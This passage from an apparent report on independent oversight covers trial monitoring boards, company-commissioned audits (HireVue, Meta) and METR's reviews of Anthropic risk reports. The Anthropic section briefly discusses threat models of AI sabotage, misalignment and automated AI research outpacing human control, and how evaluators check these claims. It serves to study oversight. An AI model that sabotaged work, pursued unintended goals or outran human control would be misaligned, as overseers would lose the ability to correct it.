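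Enforcement is still cautious in both Europe and the United States. Bruckner found no sign that the European reminders escalate to formal warning letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent its most recent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026, 19 years after Congress passed the law.

Compliance also depends on the type of study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research which found that sponsors had published the vast majority of completed studies that the FDA had asked for when it approved a drug. This record may be better because the regulator specifically requested these studies and is waiting for them. But BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026) reports that sponsors varied considerably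 in whether they posted protocols and results for post-approval studies registered in Europe.

### Experts who see the results before the company

The safeguards described so far apply before or after a trial. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, works while the trial is running.

In a blinded trial, patients, doctors and the company do not know who is getting the treatment and who the placebo. This prevents their expectations from influencing the results, but it also means that they could miss a serious danger. A small board of independent experts therefore sees the unblinded results as they accumulate and can recommend changing or stopping the trial. Such a board recommended ending the Remune trial early. If the company could see the same figures, it could stop the trial when its product happened to look good. In eight of the 42 trials in Paludan-Müller's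 sample, the sponsor could review data during the trial.

Monitoring boards normally have no power to publish or to overrule the company. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes their role as "purely advisory to the trial sponsor". *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the plan for a Dutch trial of bowel disease treatment in teenagers, has the board send its advice only to the sponsor. If the sponsor decides not to follow the advice fully, it must pass the advice to the ethics committee and explain why. This provides an outside check on how the trial is run, but it would not help much if the sponsor followed the board's advice during the trial and then issued a misleading press release.

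### AstraZeneca's three days in March

On 22 March 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine, developed with the University of Oxford, was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of about 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) described the figure as interim, meaning that it came from an analysis partway through the trial.

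The US National Institutes of Health had appointed the trial's 11-member monitoring board to oversee the main federally supported vaccine trials. Late that night, the board wrote to the company and to government officials. It said the company had used "outdated and potentially misleading" data and had chosen the most favourable figure over the most complete one, according to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a reprint of a *Washington Post* report.

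| Date in 2021 | What happened | Efficacy against symptomatic disease |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | AstraZeneca announces interim results, using data up to 17 February | 79% |
| Night of 22 March | The board objects, citing data up to 16 March | 69–75% |
| 23 March | US officials make the concern public | No new figure |
| 25 March | AstraZeneca announces its main analysis | 76% |

The board gave a range because doctors had not yet decided whether some participants' illnesses were Covid-19. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of disease. Suppose a trial confirms 60 cases among 20,000 vaccinated people and 120 among 10,000 people who received a placebo. The rates are 0.3% and 1.2%, so efficacy is 75%. If another 15 illnesses among the vaccinated turn out to be Covid-19, the first rate rises to 0.375% and efficacy falls to 69%. In the real trial, 33 possible or probable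 cases were still unresolved, and the board had strongly recommended that the company resolve them.

CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that AstraZeneca defended itself by saying it had fixed the 17 February cut-off in advance and that a preliminary look at the later data gave a consistent result. Fixing a cut-off in advance is good practice because it prevents a company from stopping when the results look best. But it does not justify leaving newer information out of a press release. The company could have reported 79% and added that more recent data pointed to a somewhat lower figure. The board had also told it weeks earlier that the 79% was "unstable".

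The board had some reason to be suspicious. In November 2020 AstraZeneca and Oxford had announced an efficacy of 70.4% from earlier trials. Jeremy Kahn (2021), in *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*, points out that this figure averaged 62.1% in people who received the planned two full doses and about 90% in a much smaller group whose first dose was half the planned amount.

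The revised result on 25 March was three percentage points below the original and one point above the board's range. The University of Oxford (2021) described it as consistent with the first announcement, and the vaccine was still 100% effective against severe disease in the trial. HIV i-Base's *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* criticized the board for undermining confidence in the vaccine and being "so far out with their own prediction". This criticism is a little unfair, since 69% was the bottom of a range that depended on unresolved cases. But the final figure suggests that the board's warning made the problem sound larger than it was.

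A later analysis of the same trial, *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine*, found 67% efficacy using data up to July 2021. It does not settle who was right in March, because it covers a longer period.

The public heard about the disagreement quickly because the board could contact officials directly. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told Politico he was copied in on the letter, according to KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Will Release More Vaccine Data As Health Officials Detail Worries* (2021). His institute issued a public statement early the next morning, about a day after the company's announcement, and the company then promised the fuller results within 48 hours. If the board had been able to write only to AstraZeneca, as in the Dutch trial, its members, who had already spent weeks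 exchanging views with the company in private, would have had to persuade it privately or break confidentiality.

The main analysis was always part of the trial plan, so the fuller figure would presumably have come out eventually. By intervening, the officials probably brought it forward and certainly told the public why it mattered. They also took a risk that was absent from a dispute over a thyroid pill. Several experts feared that a public quarrel over a few percentage points would put people off a vaccine that worked. Fauci, who backed the board's decision to raise the issue, still said the shot was "very likely a very good vaccine".

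### What a sponsor can fairly ask for

A sponsor may need to correct mistakes, file a patent application or protect patients' personal details before a paper comes out. Kasenda's team add that if one hospital publishes its own part of a large trial early, its results could mislead readers about the whole trial.

All of these concerns call for a short delay or the removal of specific details. The 2001 journal statement allows 30 to 60 days for patent review, and university rules are much the same. Kasenda's team would allow a longer restriction on publishing partial results, until the main results of the whole trial are out. Registration raises none of the usual problems with errors or privacy, because no results exist yet, but it does show competitors what a company is planning.

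European reporting rules let sponsors remove personal and commercially confidential information from the documents they publish. Some sponsors appear to have removed more than they should, since Pink Sheet's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes trial documents with entire pages blacked out. If nobody checks what was removed, a sponsor can hide a bad result under the pretext of protecting patients' identities.

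The monitoring board's direct access to officials gave AstraZeneca the least protection against error. The officials issued their statement only hours after the letter. Waiting a day for the company's reply might have produced a more accurate account of the disagreement. But AstraZeneca had published its own figure before resolving the board's objections.

The Danish contracts from 2012–13 often went further than these concerns could justify. Sponsors could review publications in 30 of the 42 trials and delay them in 21, which may be reasonable if the delay is short. Researchers were free to reject the sponsor's comments in 14 trials but had to comply in 13. A company that finds a mistake should be able to persuade the researchers to correct it, and it can protect a patent or a patient's name with a much narrower clause.

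## What happened when technology companies commissioned audits of their own products?

The law in the United States and the European Union now generally requires drug companies to report the results of their clinical trials. Technology companies that commissioned audits of their own products between 2018 and 2022 had no similar duty, so they could largely decide how much the public would see.

HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, commissioned three reviews. Laura Murphy, a civil rights leader, audited its civil rights record in the United States. The law firm Foley Hoag assessed its effect on human rights in India, and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organization that advises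 companies, did similar work on Israel and Palestine.

| Audit | Scope | What the public could read | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue, by ORCAA (released January 2021) | One kind of assessment, for early-career applicants | The auditor's eight-page report, after agreeing not to share it | Quoted a favourable line and called the case representative |
| Facebook civil rights, by Murphy (July 2020) | The main Facebook app in the United States | The auditors' full report | Acknowledged the criticism but refused some changes |
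| India, by Foley Hoag (July 2022) | Human rights risks, with no conclusion on biased moderation | Four pages written by Meta | Declined to endorse the findings |
| Israel and Palestine, by BSR (September 2022) | The crisis of May 2021 | A report written by BSR | Published a response and later progress counts |

### How HireVue described its audit

Job applicants using HireVue answer interview questions on a webcam and play short games. Algorithms turn the results into scores for eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-scoring applicants advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-scoring were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

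ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs, not the custom assessments it builds to predict outcomes such as an employee's sales. The auditors wrote that their work was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case they examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

ORCAA relied mainly on interviews. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the assessments could fail, then reviewed the company's documents and agreed on a list of fixes. According to VentureBeat, the report contains no analysis of the software's code or training data.

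The findings were mostly favourable. ORCAA concluded that HireVue's process met the main American legal standard for fair hiring, which includes a "four-fifths" test. If 75% of men pass an assessment, for example, at least 60% of women should pass. But ORCAA also found that the software had been setting aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little speech, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score those answers. This closed the gap in review rates, but it does not show whether the applicants got fairer scores. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes the company had made.

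HireVue (2021) announced that its auditor, ORCAA, had found that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA's sentence began "The assessments", in a report about one kind of assessment, so replacing "The" with the company's name made the conclusion sound as if it applied to everything HireVue sold. The press release did mention the early-career case, but called it "a representative use case", which contradicts ORCAA's own caveat.

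Readers could check this only by agreeing to HireVue's conditions. Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, wrote that to download the report, he had to promise not to share it. He therefore felt unable to quote the passages that would have supported his criticism. This condition made it hard for a journalist to show readers how the report differed from the press release. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

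HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the results. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case and that the company had not limited the auditors' access. Engler understood from the report that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination. The report confirms only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, so we cannot tell who chose the narrow scope. But HireVue was responsible for its press release, and it had the auditors' caveats when it wrote it.

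Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes a wider audit of Pymetrics, another hiring software company. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code and data behind seven of its models. They chose some of the models at random and did not tell the company beforehand what they would examine. The code stayed confidential, which protected trade secrets, but the researchers kept the right to report publicly and received their funding before delivering the results. But they did not publish detailed bias statistics for the finished models, so outsiders still had to rely on their judgement.

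### Facebook publishes severe criticism

Facebook hired Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, in May 2018 to conduct a civil rights audit, according to *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress* (Ortutay, 2020). Civil rights groups and members of Congress had called for the audit. Murphy worked with a team led by Megan Cacace from the law firm Relman Colfax and consulted more than 100 organizations. Facebook had not committed to publishing anything when she started, but it changed its position under pressure from advocates and eventually published three reports.

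In the last of them, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2020) credited the company with real improvements. It had stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or zip code, as part of a legal settlement, and had expanded its rules against voter suppression. But they called its overall approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and some of its recent decisions "vexing and heartbreaking".

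The auditors criticized Facebook most harshly for leaving up three posts by President Trump in May 2020. They thought that two of the posts facilitated voter suppression, that the third spread hateful or violent speech, and that all three clearly broke Facebook's rules. They also objected to the company's decision to exempt politicians from fact-checking.

Sandberg (2020), Facebook's chief operating officer, published a summary of the audit the same day, titled *Making Progress on Civil Rights*. She included the criticism of the Trump posts and wrote that the company "won't make every change they call for". A company can evidently summarise an adverse report fairly, though Facebook had little to gain from a misleading summary when anyone could read the original.

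Facebook adopted many of the recommendations. It hired Roy Austin as vice president for civil rights, removed the humour exception from its hate speech rules, and banned posts that called official voting methods fraudulent. It refused to send users' reports of voter interference to human reviewers or to let users appeal when a reviewer found no violation. In November 2021 it was still considering whether to require bias testing for all its AI models. It also had not decided whether politicians' posts should fall under its ban on calls to exclude people from politics because of characteristics such as race.

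The company's overall count is less informative than it looks. Meta (2021) classified the audit's 117 recommendations and actions as 65 implemented, 42 in progress or ongoing, eight under evaluation and two declined. In March 2023, *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) listed 97 as implemented or ongoing, 11 in progress, three under evaluation and six declined. The later count combined ongoing work with finished work, so the rise from 65 to 97 does not mean that Meta completed another 32 items. The list also included steps that Facebook had already taken during the audit, such as removing posts that broke its voting rules.

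Meta dropped some of the changes in January 2025. It ended its supplier diversity programme, its representation goals and its "diverse slate" policy of considering candidates from under-represented groups for jobs, according to HR Dive's *Meta joins chorus of DEI rollbacks, cutting roles and programs* (2025). All three had been on the audit's list. Austin announced his departure the same week, according to Axios (2025). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund later left Meta's civil rights advisory group in protest, according to Digital Watch's *Meta under fire for scrapping diversity and moderation policies*. Because the recommendations were public, anyone could see which ones Meta had abandoned, but Murphy's audit gave nobody the power to stop Meta.

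### What Meta withheld about India

Meta commissioned the India assessment in late 2019, after civil society groups criticised how the company handled hateful content there. Foley Hoag interviewed about 40 activists, academics and journalists, and surveyed more than 2,000 people. Its research ended in June 2021.

Six months later, the report had still not appeared. In APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), civil society groups asked Facebook to publish it. They cited a *Wall Street Journal* story about efforts by Facebook staff that could be seen as narrowing the assessment. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) describes the alleged methods as technical objections and demands for more data. A client can have good reasons to ask for more data, and Foley Hoag said at the time that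 its work was still under way.

In July 2022 Meta published its own four-page summary of Foley Hoag's findings inside a longer human rights report. TIME found that Meta had named the general areas the recommendations covered without disclosing any of the recommendations, then spent seven paragraphs on measures it was already taking. In the summary, Meta described risks "caused by third parties" and hateful speech "by end users". It included a disclaimer that publishing the summary did not mean accepting Foley Hoag's findings or methods.

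The most contentious allegation was that Facebook had protected hateful content posted by supporters of India's ruling party to preserve its access to the market. Meta wrote that the assessors had heard allegations of bias but "did not assess or reach conclusions" about them. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) points out that Meta never explained why such an important question was left out. Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more.

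Meta (2022) defended the short summary on security grounds. It cited a United Nations principle that a company's human rights disclosures should not endanger affected people or staff, and said it had consulted human rights and legal experts. The danger may have been real. In a statement published by the digital rights group Access Now, a coalition accepted that an assessment could expose Meta's staff to government targeting.

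Security concerns do not explain why Meta withheld so much. ARTICLE 19's *Meta* proposed publishing a version without the dangerous details. Foley Hoag had already kept its interviewees' identities from Meta, and it is hard to believe that publishing every recommendation for improving content moderation would have put somebody at risk. Meta had published the full assessment for Myanmar in 2018 and the recommendations for Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia in 2020.

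Some of the people who had given evidence felt betrayed. Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar interviewed by Foley Hoag, told TIME that contributors had "very clearly" described how Facebook helped fringe groups hunt interfaith couples and publish their private details. The summary did not mention this, and Manuvie called it a "cover up". Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now said that withholding the findings showed "contempt for the stakeholders" who had taken part. Because the full report was unpublished, contributors could not find out whether the lawyers had believed their evidence. Meta could still quote favourable findings from it, and defended the summary by telling critics that Foley Hoag had found that its platforms gave civil society space to organize.

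### What BSR published about Israel and Palestine

About ten weeks after the India summary, BSR published its findings on Israel and Palestine in Arabic, English and Hebrew (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*). Meta had commissioned the work in September 2021, after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta’s content decisions.

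BSR's report of the same title (2022) is narrower in scope than the India assessment. It covers only the violence of May 2021, and Meta (2022) described the work as "rapid" due diligence rather than a full impact assessment. But Meta asked BSR to examine whether the company applied its policies without bias (Meta, 2022), the question on which Foley Hoag reached no conclusion in India.

BSR found that Meta had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression, among other rights. It identified unintentional bias but no intentional bias. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now went further, saying that Meta's censorship was "fundamentally biased" and that campaigners now had "the receipts to prove it". BSR's document summarized a longer exercise and did not include everything the reviewers had learned. The important difference from India was that the evaluator wrote the summary. In a joint statement published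 by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups commended the document's release.

Meta still chose a flattering emphasis in *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, which begins its account of the findings with areas of "good practice". This did much less damage than the India summary because readers who doubted Meta's version could read BSR's.

Publication also let outsiders track Meta's response. BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta (2025) says that in September 2022 it committed to implementing ten of them. A year later, according to Meta (2024), it had completed nine, including four that were already complete when it first responded. Ten were in progress, and it had decided against the other two. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can compare them with the recommendations, which they cannot do for India.

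### How to reframe a report without a veto

A narrow scope keeps auditors from finding some problems. If a company sells ten products and hires an auditor to examine one, the auditor may truthfully report no serious problems. The company can then announce that independent auditors found none in its products. This can mislead readers about the nine products the auditor never examined, even though nobody altered or blocked the report.

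HireVue's announcement worked in much this way. The effect was subtler in India, where Meta did not claim that Foley Hoag had cleared it of bias. Meta left out the recommendations and described risks from other people's behaviour, so readers learned little about what the assessors thought Meta itself should change.

Omissions from a company's summary of an audit are harder to detect than a veto on publication. Other researchers could notice that Betty Dong's Synthroid paper had been withdrawn, whereas a press release or short summary makes an audit look public. Readers can find the omissions only if they have the auditor's own text or the auditor is free to correct the company. The same problem can arise in frontier AI, where Anthropic's private and public risk reports have differed.

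Requiring auditors' reports to be public could also discourage companies from commissioning them. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared learning about a problem they could not fix. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that companies should have to disclose audits much as listed companies disclose their accounts. If a disclosure rule covered only voluntary audits, a company could still avoid a bad report by not commissioning one.

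## What happened when METR disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own risks?

When Meta summarised Foley Hoag's findings on India, nobody outside the two organizations could compare the summary with the original. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, make that kind of comparison. METR read the private and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the public one understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from a related study.

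METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California, and has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free tokens, the units in which they measure model use. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR could therefore lose its access to Anthropic's models in a dispute, but not its income.

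### What Anthropic argues in a risk report

In a risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It divides the danger into threat models (descriptions of how things could go badly wrong) and gives each a rating such as "low" or "very low". The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and covered four threat models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

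METR disagreed with Anthropic mostly about automated research and development (R&D). If AI can do the work of researchers, dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, may arrive faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", as Chan and Huamani report.

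METR's first two reviews accepted Anthropic's main conclusions about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March, METR (2026) accepted the same conclusion for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. That version included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

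### The survey of 16 employees

The third review, published on 8 May 2026, was much more critical. It covered the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was therefore very low.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic could no longer prove it with ordinary tests, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

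Much of the problem lay in one survey question. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether, within three months, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given modest improvements to its tools and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through long tasks. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%. A survey like this can show that staff think something is less likely than not, but "very low" is a much stronger claim.

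The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was a main input in deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached a higher danger level. It put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these faults and the small number of respondents minor. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, which it had learned from its own trials with programmers. It was especially sceptical when people who had not used a model for long guessed what it might do with better tools.

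Five of the 16 employees did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without such pressure, the procedure was lopsided, because nobody would have gone back to check if one of the other 11 had misread the question and given an answer that was too reassuring.

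One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic then counted the missing answer as a no and reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate version, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

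The miscount shows what access can reveal, though one answer out of 16 does not make a model dangerous. A member of the public reading "none of the participants" could not have found the missing answer, and METR learned of it only from its correspondence with the company.

### The gap between some automation and full automation

METR's other main objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but AI could greatly speed up research without doing all of it. In METR's example, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people decide only the overall direction. The company could then truthfully report that it had not fully automated its research. Progress might still be many times faster, which is the danger the threat model is supposed to describe.

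Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before they automated, for example, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it. METR did not investigate the question deeply, because it lacked expertise in biology and cybersecurity.

After seeing METR's drafts, Anthropic was expected to make two small corrections to its report. It would state that one person had never directly answered the survey question, and it would restore the word "modest", which was in the question but missing from the report. Without that word, the report slightly overstated what staff had ruled out. METR wrote an updated review that assumed these changes and dropped the two matching criticisms. It published both versions but recommended the original, which described the report as Anthropic had first written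 it. A company deserves some credit for correcting a mistake during a review, but readers won't learn about the mistake if only the corrected version survives.

The corrections did not touch the larger objections. METR's verdict was the same in both versions.

### Accepting the answer but not the proof

METR rejected Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Private material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported the conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

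This matters more than it would in most academic disputes, because much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic launched the model. Months of uneventful public use can show that a release was safe, but only after the decision to release has been made. Anthropic could also reuse a weak argument for the next model if sixteen employees ticked the same box again, and so draw the same conclusion when it was no longer true. METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that already existed when the review came out.

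An organization can easily make a mixed verdict like this sound like approval. For example, it could truthfully say of the May review that "METR agrees that the risk is very low" while leaving out everything METR had spent two months on.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated R&D at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* expressed noticeably less confidence in that rating than before.

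METR reviewed these two sections separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. It describes the evaluators' work as relatively lightweight because they had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Reading the internal report let the reviewers test Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not determine from it whether the company had left something out of both versions.

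The review of automated R&D followed on 5 November and drew on much more evidence, because METR had by then spent weeks inside the company examining other private data.

The disagreement was about an early warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to a faster increase in computing power or other resources.

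Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this to investors the day the report came out.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

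Anthropic's sentence was literally defensible, since its best guess was below two and it suspected that the truth was lower still. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.97 and 1.2, which would give readers very different ideas of how close the company was to its own threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any measurement of this sort. HireVue had made its audit sound better by omitting the auditor's caveat, and Anthropic's public wording had a similar effect, though the caveat it omitted was its own. It is also hard to see how including that caveat would have revealed a trade secret.

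In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Overall, METR wrote, the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

These two positions are compatible. An early threshold is meant to give people time to act, so it can be reached before there is any immediate danger. A company that describes itself as safely below the threshold when it may be at it uses up some of that time.

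### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The other document METR published on 5 November was its own study of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI, rather than a review of the company's argument.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse the data.

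METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore depended on the company's records of how well those models had performed.

One useful record was the date on which each model became available to most employees. A model that Anthropic never releases does not appear on the public timeline, but it can still help staff build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise carried on at its old pace. Including the internal models made that explanation much harder to believe.

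METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the best score rose before and after October 2025. For example, if it rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterward, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
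| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main result. It accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produced results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

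The figure of 1.4 matters because it would put Anthropic well short of its threshold. METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier models might have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Or other developers might tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make them a misleading comparison. The first explanation supports the lower figure and the second supports the higher one, and the published numbers are not enough to decide between them.

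METR ruled out a faster increase in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, but it was less sure what had caused it. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

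"Twice as fast" can mean twice Anthropic's old pace or twice the pace it would manage now without AI. If METR's rough figures are right, Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would then be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so its current pace is about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its historical rate of progress even though AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its threshold uses the historical comparison, whereas Benzinga understood the public statement in August to be about research with and without AI. This difference may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's wording and METR's, but not all of it, since Anthropic itself had written privately that it might be exceeding the factor of two "overall".

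Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and personal speedups are a poor guide to the company's. Suppose a project takes ten days, four spent writing code and six waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, those four days shrink to eight hours, but the project still takes more than six days, which makes it only about 1.6 times faster overall.

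The estimate also applied only to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's team was also not unanimous about the doubling.

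### What the redactions took away

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing its redactions. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

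This is almost the reverse of the Synthroid case. Boots kept Betty Dong's conclusion out of print for years, but once her paper appeared, any pharmacologist could examine its measurements. METR's conclusion came out a week after its fieldwork ended, but most of the best evidence for it may never be published.

Readers can still check part of the argument, because the index and the different ways of analysing it are public. These support an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9. METR chose two over 1.4, another candidate, based on evidence the public cannot see. It acknowledged that this left readers dependent on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

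According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found nothing, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would obviously prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the study's most important finding, because it concerns what happens next, and it is one of the hardest for an outsider to test. METR's readers cannot check it the way Fussey and Murray's readers could check the match rate, by dividing eight confirmed matches by 42 alerts.

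The redacted evidence may not favour Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the published analysis is only the part METR was allowed to show, and that the full case for acceleration is stronger. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Publishing it might therefore have prompted more debate without settling the question.

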